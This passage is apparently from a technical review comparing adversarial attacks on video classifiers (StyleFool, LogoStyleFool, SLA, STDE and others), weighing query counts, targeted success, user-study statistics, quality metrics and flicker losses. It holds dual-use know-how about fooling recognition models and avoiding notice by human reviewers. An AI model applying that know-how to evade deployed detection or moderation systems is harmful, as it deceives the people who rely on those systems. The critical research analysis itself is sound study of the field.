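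In targeted attacks, a loose limit can leave the target video visible, because the attack starts from that video and can stop before removing it completely. Cao and colleagues show an example at a limit of 0.20 in which the two videos appear on top of each other. Untargeted attacks have no second video to remove, and the researchers found that looser limits made little visible difference.

Judging by this experiment, a large part of the patch attack's advantage seems to come from allowing a more visible change. At 0.20, StyleFool's targeted attacks on HMDB-51 averaged 2,202 queries, almost the same as STDE's 2,165 in the LocalStyleFool tests. Both results show part of another video, STDE's sharply through a few windows and StyleFool's faintly across the frame. The close match may be a coincidence, since the figures come from different samples, and on UCF-101 StyleFool still needed more than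 twice as many queries as STDE.

### How much styling saves over restricted attacks

In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101 clips, StyleFool averaged 65,066 queries, at least 44 per cent fewer than V-BAD, the most efficient restricted attack in the same tests. Both attacks always succeeded against I3D on HMDB-51, where StyleFool averaged 23,556 queries and V-BAD 42,508.

In untargeted attacks, all the methods succeeded on every clip. StyleFool needed 36 to 70 per cent fewer queries than V-BAD, depending on the dataset and model.

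Comparing StyleFool with another restricted attack gives a clearer measure of what styling contributes, because both use the same noise-based search. Cao and colleagues describe the other attack as StyleFool without style transfer. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, it needed at least 209,847 queries on average, more than three times as many as StyleFool. In the other three targeted tests, StyleFool needed 63 to 66 per cent fewer queries.

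Two other differences may help explain why StyleFool needs fewer queries. The restricted attack starts from a random video of the target class, while StyleFool selects one. StyleFool's task is also easier because its final clip has to be close to the stylised clip instead of the original, so it can differ from the original much more than any restricted attack would allow.

### Can a patch force a chosen label?

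Several researchers have doubted that patches suit targeted attacks. Cao and colleagues, in the LogoStyleFool paper, blame the limited search space of reinforcement learning, while Tang and colleagues blame the small area that a patch changes. STDE succeeded in all its targeted attacks, which seems to contradict both claims, but its patches were much larger.

The next table lists results for targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101. Rows from different papers are not directly comparable, because Tang and colleagues let the attacks use the model's scores and up to 300,000 queries, while Jiang and colleagues revealed only the top label and allowed up to 50,000 queries.

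| Tests by | Attack | Success | Average queries | Occluded area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Adv-watermark | 2% | 1,259 | 6.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | PatchAttack, plain colours | 5% | 33,021 | 5.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Bullet-screen comments | 8% | 27,608 | 7.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | LogoStyleFool | 44% | 22,994 | 5.5% |
| Tang and colleagues | Sparse-RS, random colours | 57% | 14,013 | 5.0% |
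| Tang and colleagues | SLA | 65% | 9,288 | 4.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Sparse-RS, random colours | 4% | 47,811 | 25.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | White comments placed by STDE's search | 18% | 3,410 | 23.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Comments filled with the target video | 24% | 3,265 | 23.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | PatchAttack, texture from the target video | 82% | 16,485 | 25.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | STDE | 100% | 2,700 | 18.7% |
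| Cao and colleagues, LocalStyleFool | STDE | 100% | 2,910 | not given |
| Cao and colleagues, LocalStyleFool | StyleFool | 100% | 73,104 | whole frame |
| Cao and colleagues, LocalStyleFool | LocalStyleFool | 100% | 70,425 | chosen regions |

Patches can make the model output a label the attacker chose. Sparse-RS did this on 57 per cent of clips with a small patch of random colours, without a logo or borrowed style.

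### Size, content or search?

Size can't explain the differences among the attacks that Tang and colleagues tested. Their patches all covered between 4.9 and 7.2 per cent of the frame, yet success ranged from 2 to 65 per cent, and the comments covered the largest area but usually failed. Making a patch bigger doesn't necessarily help, either. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, comments that covered 23.4 per cent of the video reached the target label on less than a quarter of clips. Allowing LogoStyleFool's logos to grow raised success by only six percentage points.

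The content of the patch matters much more. The three most successful attacks in those tests, SLA, Sparse-RS and LogoStyleFool, can all change individual areas inside the patch to raise the target label's score. When Jiang and colleagues filled STDE's windows with plain colour or random noise instead of a second video, targeted attacks couldn't find even a starting candidate with the target label.

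Tang and colleagues tested only the plain-colour version of PatchAttack, so its 5 per cent result is weak evidence about patches with better textures. The textured version reached 82 per cent in Jiang and colleagues' test, although its patches were five times larger.

For the comment attack, Cao and colleagues found that a larger batch of trials at each step mainly increased the number of queries. When the reward stopped improving, the target label's score was usually on the order of one in a thousand. This is consistent with the idea that no arrangement of those comments would have worked, in which case another search method would have failed too. Reinforcement learning may still be a poor way to find a suitable patch when the content is fixed.

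Success also depends on how much information the model returns. Sparse-RS succeeded on 57 per cent of clips when it received scores but on only 4 per cent when it received labels, even though its patches were five times larger with labels. With only labels, random search can't detect whether a small change has helped. The lower query limit in Jiang and colleagues' test probably isn't the main reason for the failures, because the test with scores used far fewer queries than that on average.

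The same effect appears in untargeted attacks. Jiang and colleagues tested bullet-screen comments as an attack, both with the model's scores and with only its labels. In five of six tests, withholding the scores lowered the fooling rate by 9 to 17 percentage points. In the sixth, the rate rose by about three points, which may be chance.

STDE works with label-only access, but it probably needs a larger patch because it can't adjust the pixels of the second video. But the 18.7 per cent patch area that Cao and colleagues criticise in the LogoStyleFool paper applies to C3D. On the same dataset, Jiang and colleagues' other two victim models, Non-local (which adds links between distant parts of a clip) and TPN (which analyses actions at several speeds), gave the target label with patches covering only about 9 per cent of the video.

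### Does a stylised logo beat random colours?

SLA leads Sparse-RS in the table, but the two are nearly even across all the tests. Tang and colleagues ran eight targeted tests, attacking C3D and I3D on four datasets. SLA succeeded more often in five, Sparse-RS in two, and they tied in one. SLA's largest lead was 8 points, while Sparse-RS led by 20 points against C3D on Kinetics-400 (59 per cent to 39). On average across the eight tests, Sparse-RS succeeded on 54 per cent of clips and SLA on 53.

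Sparse-RS also needed fewer queries than SLA in three of the eight tests. The results give little reason to think that targeted patches succeed more often with a logo and a borrowed style than with random colours that have the same freedom to change. Styled patches could still be worthwhile if viewers find them less suspicious.

In untargeted attacks, Sparse-RS, which uses random colours, needed few queries when it succeeded. On UCF-101, it fooled C3D on 98 per cent of clips with an average of 214 queries, while SLA fooled it on 96 per cent with an average of 3,314. On Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-700, however, Sparse-RS fooled C3D on only 64 and 69 per cent of clips, while SLA reached 97 and 98 per cent with about 1,600 queries. Even the watermarks made C3D misclassify 69 per cent of UCF-101 clips.

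### Averages that leave out the failures

A low average number of queries can mean that an attack stops before it succeeds. Adv-watermark averaged only 1,259 queries in the targeted test on C3D, but it succeeded on just 2 per cent of clips. Cao and colleagues say that most of its searches converged on a poor solution long before they reached the query limit.

SLA's average of 9,288 queries is also hard to interpret, because it either excludes failed attacks or includes failures that stopped well before the 300,000-query limit. The attack failed on 35 per cent of clips, so counting each failure at the full 300,000 queries would put the average above 105,000.

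StyleFool's comparison with restricted attacks counts a clip that reaches the limit as 300,000 queries. By that rule, SLA's average would be

0.65 × 9,288 + 0.35 × 300,000 ≈ 111,000,

which is higher than StyleFool's 65,066. This may be too harsh if SLA's failed searches ended early. It does show that the published averages can't establish that SLA is seven times as efficient as StyleFool, because StyleFool's average includes the difficult clips.

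### Samples, access and victim models

These experiments used small samples. Tang and colleagues attacked 100 clips from each dataset, as did Cao and colleagues in StyleFool. LocalStyleFool used 150 clips "from all datasets", which could mean 150 in total or 150 from each. Jiang and colleagues sampled one clip per class, giving 101 from UCF-101 and 400 from Kinetics-400.

An attack that truly fails 3 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on all 100 clips. Chance could also easily produce the 8-point gap between SLA and Sparse-RS on UCF-101, but the difference between SLA's 65 per cent and the comments' 8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

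Results for the same attack also vary from paper to paper. Untargeted attacks using bullet-screen comments fooled C3D on 71 per cent of UCF-101 clips in Jiang and colleagues' test with scores, 83 per cent in the LogoStyleFool paper, 90 per cent in the original comment paper and 94 per cent in Tang and colleagues' tests. Jiang and colleagues allowed only 10,000 queries, which may explain the lowest figure.

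Targeted results vary even more between papers. For comments, the LogoStyleFool paper reports 16 per cent and Tang and colleagues report 8. For Sparse-RS, it reports 76 per cent, apparently for targeted attacks, and they report 57. LogoStyleFool itself reached the target on 63 to 73 per cent of HMDB-51 clips against C3D in its own paper, but on 46 per cent in Tang and colleagues' later paper. These differences are large enough to change the order of some attacks. Both papers report the same accuracy for C3D and the same query limit, so the differences probably come from the choice of clips, target labels or attack settings.

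The attacks also had different levels of access to the models. STDE used only the top label, while the targeted versions of LogoStyleFool and SLA appear to need scores for lower-ranked labels too. This makes STDE's low query counts more impressive, and the success rates of SLA and LogoStyleFool might fall against a system that returns less information.

Results from different papers may not be comparable even when the victim models share a name. I3D labelled 87.6 per cent of UCF-101 test clips correctly in the StyleFool paper but only 61.7 per cent in Tang and colleagues' paper. C3D's accuracy ranged only from 83.5 to 86.3 per cent across the five papers, so comparisons using C3D are safer. Tang and colleagues attacked only clips that the model had labelled correctly, so existing errors didn't count as successes, but the two versions of I3D may still differ in robustness.

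### Newer models

The five papers tested C3D, I3D, R3D, Non-local and TPN, which all rely on convolution. None tested a video transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate parts of a clip to one another, or a video-language model, which describes a clip or answers questions about it in text. *From Pretrain to Pain* attacks video foundation models, but with a norm-bounded change, so it doesn't compare patches with style changes.

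Results on older models give little basis for predicting which attack would do better on newer ones. In Jiang and colleagues' untargeted tests on UCF-101, patches had to cover 4.1 per cent of the video to fool C3D but only 0.7 per cent to fool Non-local. Video-language models would also need a different measure of success. They can describe the same action in many ways, so researchers would have to decide which answers count as wrong before comparing fooling rates.

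## Do people notice the change?

Success rates and query counts don't show whether a person would notice that a clip had been altered. Papers on these attacks call their results natural, imperceptible or indistinguishable, often as if the words meant the same thing. In the StyleFool paper, Cao and colleagues even describe their changes as "observable but imperceptible".

These words cover four claims. A change may be invisible, so that a viewer can't find it even when comparing the clip with the original. It may be visible but look ordinary, as a warm tint does. The viewer may still understand the content. And the viewer may not suspect that anyone has tampered with the clip. The table gives plausible answers for five changes to a clip of a haircut.

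| Change | Invisible | Looks ordinary | Action still clear | Unlikely to arouse suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on every pixel | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Channel logo in a corner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Channel logo over the scissors | No | Mostly | Perhaps not | Perhaps |
| Green skin | No | No | Yes | No |
| Part of another video over the hands | No | No | No | No |

The LocalStyleFool paper separates two of these ideas. Cao and colleagues define naturalness as how well colours, textures and overall appearance fit what people know of the world, and realness as how much a clip seems to have come straight from a camera, with almost no traces of processing. Realness is close to the absence of suspicion but not the same, because viewers can tell that a channel logo was added after filming, yet few would take it for an attack.

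### How patches and style changes look wrong

When patches fail, it is usually because they hide the action or have no connection with the scene. Cao and colleagues argue that anyone checking uploads could easily spot STDE's patches, which show part of another video.

Style changes leave every object in view but can give it an impossible colour, such as the green skin in StyleFool. StyleFool also produced blue leaves when it chose styles only by how confidently the model recognised them. A viewer may accept a green wall but not a green face, so a style attack on the whole frame has to give every recognisable object a believable colour, whereas a patch only needs one believable reason to be in the scene.

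Using bullet-screen comments as the patch limits what it can contain. Tang and colleagues point out that altering the comments' pixels to strengthen the attack would make the comments more conspicuous.

### StyleFool's naturalness test

Cao and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and split them into two groups of 80. In the naturalness test, each person watched 10 altered and 10 clean clips and rated each on a five-point scale from "very unnatural" to "very natural". Altered clips got positive ratings 51 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for clean clips.

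Cao and colleagues compared the ratings with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than another, and got p = 0.07. If viewers found both kinds of clip equally natural, about 7 per cent of such studies would show a difference at least this large. Researchers usually want this figure below 5 per cent before they call a difference significant. The team therefore could not rule out that there was no difference, and took this as a sign that the altered clips remained comfortable to watch.

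A non-significant difference does not show that two things are equal, because a small study or noisy measurements can hide a real difference. A p-value of 0.07 is, if anything, weak evidence that a difference exists. Eighty people rated 10 clips of each kind, giving up to 800 ratings per kind. If the ratings were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 6-point gap would run from about 1 to 11 points. Ratings by the same person or of the same clip tend to be similar, so this interval is only a rough guide, and the paper's own test doesn't quite exclude zero. But a gap of 10 points would fit the data well.

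To show that the clips looked equally natural, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a gap they would ignore, and then show that the real gap was smaller. Fazlija and colleagues build such a tolerance into their definition. The Mann-Whitney test also treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, although every participant rated both kinds of clip. Comparing each person's average ratings for altered and clean clips would cancel out the difference between generous and harsh raters, and would normally detect a smaller gap.

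### What counts as chance?

The other 80 participants took the realness test. Each watched 10 altered clips beside their originals and chose one of five answers.

| Answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Only the clean clip is real (correct) | 32% |
| Only the altered clip is real | 31% |
| Both are real | 25% |
| Neither is real | 4% |
| Unable to judge | 8% |

Picking at random from five answers would be right 20 per cent of the time, so 32 per cent is better than guessing. Cao and colleagues describe it as much lower than random guessing, which would be true if there were only two answers, since guessing would then be right half the time.

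The same results support the paper's conclusion better when the two clips are compared directly. Participants picked only one clip as real in 63 per cent of responses, and they picked the clean clip in 32 per cent. They therefore chose the clean clip 51 per cent of the time when they picked only one, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the "both are real" answers are included, participants accepted the clean clip as real 57 per cent of the time and the altered clip 56 per cent.

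People who weren't paying attention would also produce results close to chance. The clips lasted seven seconds on average, but participants took about an hour over ten pairs, so many probably left the page open while they did something else. The team ignored answers given in under 10 seconds, which removes careless clicks but not answers from people who were distracted. Adding a few clips with obvious faults would have shown whether participants could spot a change at all.

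### Patches and styles side by side

The LocalStyleFool study compared both style attacks with an obvious change, STDE's patches. Cao and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded three who finished much faster than the clips take to play. The other 97 rated 20 clean clips and each attack's altered versions from 1 to 5 for how natural they looked. The averages were 2.32 for STDE, 3.06 for StyleFool, 3.45 for LocalStyleFool and 3.60 for the clean clips.

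Even the clean clips scored well below 5, and participants in the StyleFool study called clean clips "very natural" only 15 per cent of the time. Many of these clips are small, compressed amateur recordings, and asking people about naturalness encourages them to look for faults. An attack's score therefore means little without the score for clean clips. LocalStyleFool scored 1.55 below the top of the scale but only 0.15 below the clean clips.

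Poor footage may also hide faults that would stand out in a sharp recording. If so, the attacks would look less natural on a modern platform than they did in the studies. But reviewers can't block everything that looks odd if many genuine uploads look slightly odd too.

In the realness test, participants compared LocalStyleFool with each of the other versions in turn.

| LocalStyleFool compared with | Only LocalStyleFool is real | Only the other is real | Both are real | Neither is real |
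|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDE | 51.5% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% |
| StyleFool | 40.2% | 20.6% | 29.9% | 9.3% |
| Clean clip | 34.0% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 2.1% |

Including "both are real" answers, about 17 per cent of participants accepted STDE's clips as real, 51 per cent accepted StyleFool's and 64 per cent accepted the clean ones. LocalStyleFool's figure was between 61 and 70 per cent, depending on the comparison.

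Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of people out of 97, so each row seems to rest on one answer per participant. That is enough to show that STDE's patches looked worse than LocalStyleFool's changes, because 50 people chose only LocalStyleFool as real and 6 chose only STDE. The comparison between LocalStyleFool and clean clips is much less certain, because 36 people chose only the clean clip and 33 chose only LocalStyleFool. With so few answers, the true share choosing the clean clip, among people who choose only one, could be anywhere from about 40 to 64 per cent.

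These results count against large patches made from another video. They say little about small patches with a familiar appearance, such as logos.

### Do viewers accept a stylised logo?

Tang and colleagues tested viewers' reactions to SLA's restyled corner logos. They split 100 people into two equal groups, and the first group rated the naturalness of 15 clean and 15 altered clips from three datasets without knowing which were which. Clean clips were rated only slightly more natural overall, and on HMDB-51 a larger share of altered clips than clean clips reached a score of 4.

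The 15 altered clips came from three datasets, so each probably supplied only about five. One blurred or badly framed clean clip could easily explain the reversal on HMDB-51. The result still suggests that a restyled logo doesn't make an otherwise normal clip look strange.

The second group judged whether the attack had damaged the meaning. The researchers showed them each altered clip with its original, told them which was altered, and asked them to rate the effect from "very affected" to "very unaffected". Participants rated more than half of the altered clips from each dataset "very unaffected", including over 60 per cent of those from UCF-101. Tang and colleagues report some effect on meaning in fewer than 20 per cent of altered clips from UCF-101 and HMDB-51, and in fewer than 30 per cent from Kinetics-400.

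Showing participants the original makes this test easier for the attacker, because they already know what the person in the clip is doing. A stricter test would show only the altered clip and ask for the action. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test with handwritten digits. Five annotators named the digit in each of 1,800 altered images per attack, and gave the original digit 88 to 93 per cent of the time. The team had adjusted every attack to reach about 90 per cent, so that they could compare how well the attacks fooled classifiers when each preserved the meaning about equally. No video study in this group has done the same.

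In another study by Tang and colleagues, each participant watched 20 clips with a logo in a corner, 20 with a logo in the centre and 20 clean ones. On a scale where 5 meant that an anomaly was very hard to notice, corner logos averaged 4.2 and central logos 2.7. On a second scale, where 5 meant that the anomaly severely disturbed understanding, corner logos averaged 2.1 and central logos 3.8. The paper doesn't give the clean clips' scores, which would have shown how often people report an anomaly when there isn't one.

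None of these tests included an ordinary logo or a patch of random colours, so they can't show whether viewers find SLA's logos less suspicious than random colours, which reach the target label about as often.

### What image-quality scores measure

User studies cost money, so many papers also report automatic scores. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the simplest. For values between 0 and 1, it is

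PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE),

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images. Higher is better. This is the ℓ2 norm on a different scale, so it has the same weaknesses. In the first section's example, the faint noise gets 30 decibels, the colour shift 20 and the patch 19.

Structural similarity, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images, usually by brightness. Leaving out two small constants, the score for windows a and b is

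SSIM = [2μₐμ_b / (μₐ² + μ_b²)] × [2σₐ_b / (σₐ² + σ_b²)],

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and σₐ_b the covariance, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. Take a window with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01. Raising every value by 0.1 gives 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. Adding or subtracting 0.1 at random leaves the mean alone but doubles the variance, which gives 1 × 0.67 = 0.67. PSNR is 20 decibels in both cases, so SSIM is better at separating an even change in brightness from grain.

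LPIPS passes two images through a trained neural network and compares the resulting features position by position. Its designers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections of images by the mean and covariance of their features. For both measures, a lower score means greater similarity.

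Cao and colleagues calculated three of these scores for targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101 clips. V-BAD is one of the restricted attacks.

| Clips compared | SSIM | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and V-BAD | 0.79 | 28.5 | 119 |
| Original and StyleFool | 0.41 | 13.0 | 216 |
| Stylised clip and finished StyleFool clip | 0.87 | 29.4 | 73 |

StyleFool does far worse than V-BAD on all three scores. Its PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 57 steps on the 255-step colour scale. Most of this change comes from the restyling, since the final pixel search changes the stylised clip much less (last row).

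Cao and colleagues reasonably call it unfair to compare restricted and unrestricted attacks in this way. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure distance from an original that a viewer on a video site never sees. Repainting a blue wall beige counts as an error even if the beige wall looks normal. FID compares whole collections rather than matching each clip with its original, but it still treats the originals' colours and textures as the standard. A poor score can therefore show that a change is large, but not that it looks unnatural.

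A high score can also be misleading. The next table combines results for four colour attacks on ImageNet photographs. The scores come from *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which also used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to measure whether the original and altered images show similar subjects. The last column comes from a test by Zhang and colleagues, who showed annotators each altered photograph beside its original and asked which one a computer had modified. Wrong answers half the time would mean that people couldn't tell.

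| Attack | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | CLIP similarity (higher is closer) | Annotators chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 16.9% |
| ACE | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 11.2% |
| ColorFool | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 6.7% |
| Natural Color Fool | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 2.6% |

SSIM ranks the four attacks in the same order as the annotators did, but only when the scores are compared to the third decimal place. People noticed one change 83 per cent of the time even though its SSIM was 0.99. The attack by Bhattad and colleagues changes little except colour, so SSIM, which is based on brightness, misses most of its effect. CLIP similarity, which concerns only the subject, nearly reverses the annotators' order.

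These annotators did far better than StyleFool's participants, who were right only about half the time when they picked one clip. The colour attacks may have been more obvious, but differences in attention and picture quality could also explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues left out photographs of people for ethical reasons, so their test had none of the green skin that makes style changes on video look wrong.

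### Does diffusion-based editing look more natural?

A diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, has learned what photographs usually look like, so an attack that works through it should be less likely to produce impossible colours. Zhang and colleagues first train such a model further on the single photograph they want to attack, so that it generates close variations of it. Then they nudge each of its T steps. A step that would normally aim for the mean μ aims instead for

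μ + (c/T)Σg,

where Σ is the step's variance, g is the direction that makes the wrong label more likely, and c sets the strength of the attack.

With the diffusion edits at c = 5, annotators mistook the original for the altered picture 31.2 per cent of the time, nearly twice the best figure for a colour attack. At c = 20, this fell to 25.4 per cent, while the average success rate against eight other classifiers, three of them trained to resist attacks, rose from 51.6 to 59.6 per cent. Natural Color Fool had a higher success rate, 66.2 per cent, but its changes were the easiest to spot. The diffusion edits were clearly harder to spot than the colour changes, but people still identified the altered picture at least two-thirds of the time.

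A diffusion model can also change too much of an image. Pan and colleagues show that ACA, an earlier diffusion attack, removed a woman from a sled while keeping the rest of the scene plausible. Such a picture might look entirely natural but fail to preserve the content. Their method, SCA, records the noise needed at each step to rebuild the original, then changes only the starting point. A language model that accepts images writes a detailed caption to guide the rebuilding. The picture drifted from the original when the caption was short, while without a caption it hardly changed and the attack failed.

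SCA's images stayed much closer to the originals than ACA's, with an LPIPS of 0.14 against 0.60, and with no apparent loss in success. The two methods' average success rates against other classifiers are within one percentage point of each other when the model used to build the attack is excluded. SCA's published averages are higher, but they include that model, while ACA's leave it out.

Pan and colleagues also used five programs that score a picture's quality without seeing the original. Images from both SCA and ACA scored higher than the unaltered photographs on all five. The researchers explain that these programs learned partly from retouched pictures, which people often prefer. A high score therefore shows that an image is attractive but doesn't guarantee that it looks unaltered.

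Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks on people, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models, and none passed as unmodified. Between 61 and 74 people rated each colour attack and 50 rated each diffusion attack. The diffusion attacks were generally harder to notice, but the team concluded that more complex attacks are not always less noticeable.

Fazlija and colleagues' comparison of ACA with SemAdv, a colour attack, shows again why the test has to include genuine images. Participants rated SemAdv's altered images higher on average, but their ratings of ACA's images were closer to those they gave genuine images. The researchers argue that ACA could therefore count as the better of the two. ACA had the worst SSIM and LPIPS scores of the ten attacks that Pan and colleagues compared.

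Newer methods try to avoid a trade-off between the picture's appearance and the attack's strength. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) deals with them in two separate stages. *ScoreAdv* (2025) gradually shifts the generated images towards the wrong label and uses a map of the important areas to add details from a reference picture. Its claim to the best image quality so far needs the same caution as SCA's scores.

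A diffusion attack can look natural and still be impractical for someone without access to the model's internals. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) warns that, in strict black-box settings, such an attack may change a picture in ways that don't suit the victim model, and so can be less effective than an attack that uses the model's outputs to guide its changes. These diffusion experiments also used still images. On video, an edit that looks natural in one frame can flicker if the diffusion model redraws each frame slightly differently.

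## Does the change stay consistent from frame to frame?

Suppose a style attack turns the wall green in a video of a haircut. If the green is a little darker in every other frame, the wall flickers when the video plays, although no single frame looks wrong.

Restyling each frame separately easily causes flicker, because neither the content loss nor the style loss links one frame to the next. Many different pictures also have about equally low losses. Because the Gram matrix discards position, a streak of texture can land on the left of the wall in one frame and on the right in the next with the same style loss. Slight changes in lighting or camera noise may be enough to make the program switch from one version to the other.

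### Penalising flicker without penalising movement

To keep the change consistent, StyleFool predicts each altered frame from the previous one and penalises departures from the prediction. Penalising every difference between neighbouring frames would be simpler, but it would also penalise real movement. If an arm swings across the picture, for example, the program could reduce that penalty only by blurring or fading the arm.

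The prediction relies on optical flow, which the program computes beforehand. For each position in frame i+1, the flow gives the place in frame i where the same piece of the scene was. A warp function W copies the altered colour from that place. Some positions have no true source, such as a bit of wall that the arm has just uncovered. A mask O gives these positions a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. With x′ᵢ for altered frame i and HWC for the number of values in a frame, the temporal loss is

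L_temporal = (1/HWC) Σ Oᵢ₊₁ (x′ᵢ₊₁ − W(x′ᵢ))².

Cao and colleagues add this up over the 15 pairs of neighbouring frames in a 16-frame clip.

In this example, with invented numbers, each frame is a row of four grey pixels. A bright ball one pixel wide moves from position 2 to position 3, and the restyling darkens it slightly as it moves.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered frame 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
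| Frame 1 after warping | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Altered frame 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The warp moves the ball's value of 0.8 to position 3, where frame 2 has 0.7, so the squared error there is 0.1² = 0.01. At position 2 the warped frame still contains the ball, but the mask removes the error because the background there has only just appeared. The loss is 0.01/4 = 0.0025, all from the ball's change in brightness. A plain frame difference would give (0.6² + 0.5²)/4 = 0.1525, almost entirely because the ball moved. With the warp but no mask, the loss would be 0.0925, and most of it would remain even if the ball's brightness stayed constant.

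### Where the temporal loss fails

The loss depends on how accurate the flow estimate is. If the estimate misses the ball's movement and treats the whole row as still, the warp changes nothing and the mask removes nothing. The penalty returns to 0.1525, and the program can reduce it by fading the ball or leaving a faint copy of it at position 2. Fast movement, blur and plain surfaces make flow hard to estimate.

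The mask has to exempt newly uncovered pixels, so their colour doesn't have to match the colour they had before something passed in front of them. For example, when a person walks past the green wall, the wall can reappear in a different green.

The penalty for slow drift is also very small. If a pixel's colour shifts by 0.15 in a single jump, the squared penalty is 0.0225. If it shifts by 0.01 in each of 15 steps, the total is only 0.0015. This makes sense for flicker, since viewers notice a jump more readily than a gradual change, but the colours could change a lot over a long clip.

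StyleFool's tests used 16-frame clips, which last less than a second, so they did not measure consistency over longer videos. An attacker might restyle a longer video in 16-frame pieces, because C3D accepts no more than 16 frames at once. The loss would then connect the frames within each piece but not the last frame of one piece with the first frame of the next. At 24 frames per second, the colours could jump every two-thirds of a second. Cao and colleagues also expect long videos to be harder because scenes and actions change, and a single style image may no longer suit them. They suggest taking several style images at equal intervals, but this would create more points where the style could visibly switch.

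Cao and colleagues claim that a short clip changes little, and they support this by comparing its first frame with later ones. Structural similarity (SSIM) averaged 0.59 with the second frame, 0.54 with the middle frame and 0.51 with the last. These scores are low for frames that should look alike, but movement lowers SSIM even when the colours stay the same, and most of the difference is already present by the second frame.

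StyleFool's last stage, the pixel search, does not use the temporal loss. By default, the search can change each pixel value by up to 0.05 in either direction, so in the worst case a value could jump by 0.1 between frames. That is about 26 steps on the 255-step scale, on top of any flicker from the restyling.

Cao and colleagues say that including the temporal loss in this stage might improve consistency but could take more queries, because the changes in neighbouring frames would have to match. They argue that the search does little harm as it stands, partly because SSIM between the stylised and finished clips is above 0.76. That figure averages frame-by-frame comparisons, so it would be much the same whether the added noise stayed still or changed in every frame, and it hardly measures flicker.

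### A score for patches

LogoStyleFool and SLA have no temporal loss, but the teams measured consistency afterwards with a temporal inconsistency score. It uses the same warp and mask, with absolute differences instead of squared ones:

E(t, s) = (1/HWC) Σ O |xₜ − W(xₛ)|

Score = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [E(t, 1) + E(t, t − 1)], for t from 2 to T.

Here T is the number of frames. The score compares each frame with the previous one to measure flicker, and with the first one to measure drift. Lower scores are better. The next table gives the scores for targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101 clips.

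| Attack | Cao and colleagues, LogoStyleFool | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack, plain colours | 65.35 | 75.62 |
| Adv-watermark | 5.26 | 4.66 |
| Bullet-screen comments | 5.07 | 3.80 |
| Sparse-RS, random colours | not given | 4.98 |
| LogoStyleFool | 4.24 and 4.16 (two versions) | 3.76 |
| SLA | not tested | 4.38 |

Apart from PatchAttack, the attacks differ very little. The score for comments fell by 1.27 from one paper to the other, more than the range of the other attacks in either paper. The order also changes with the victim model. For targeted attacks on I3D, Cao and colleagues report 3.19 for comments, and 3.51 and 3.67 for the two versions of LogoStyleFool.

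These scores are hard to interpret without the scores of the unaltered clips, which neither set of results includes. Even an unaltered clip would score above zero, because the flow estimate contains errors, the lighting changes and compression adds noise. If unaltered UCF-101 clips scored 4.0, LogoStyleFool would have added almost no inconsistency, but if they scored 2.0, it would have doubled it. An opaque logo could even lower the score by covering a hard-to-predict part of the scene.

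Comparing the two logo attacks also suggests that the background strongly influences the score. Tang and colleagues apply the same pixel changes to SLA's logo in every frame, while LogoStyleFool's cosine waves run through the whole clip and can alter the logo differently from frame to frame. If the score mainly measured flicker inside the logo, SLA should do clearly better. In eight targeted tests, SLA scored lower five times and higher three times, and the two attacks' scores never differed by more than about 0.6.

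### Is PatchAttack really that inconsistent?

In the LogoStyleFool paper, Cao and colleagues attribute PatchAttack's high score to its solid colours. Solid colour alone can't explain the score, because a plain rectangle that stays in place doesn't flicker. To raise the score, the patch would have to move or change colour between frames, or disrupt the flow estimate, which has no texture to follow inside a plain patch.

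PatchAttack's published score of 65.35 is also suspiciously high. The definition doesn't give a scale for the pixel values, but the scores presumably use 0 to 255, because no score could exceed 2 on a scale from 0 to 1. PatchAttack's patches covered 6.3 per cent of the frame. If they jumped to a new place in every frame and contrasted with the scene as strongly as black with white, they would add about 64 to the score. The published score is therefore close to the worst that patches of this size could cause directly.

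Other PatchAttack scores go beyond that. The same paper reports 274.53 for untargeted attacks on C3D with HMDB-51, where the patches covered 6.2 per cent of the frame, although a clip of pure static, with every value random in each frame, would score only about 170. In Tang and colleagues' tests on I3D with HMDB-51, PatchAttack scored 303.34 in targeted attacks but 15.79 in untargeted ones, even though the patches covered about 5 per cent of the frame both times. Unless the papers use some other scale, the calculation probably went wrong for some clips. PatchAttack may well flicker more than the other attacks, but these figures can't show how much more.

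### Logos, comments and patches that come and go

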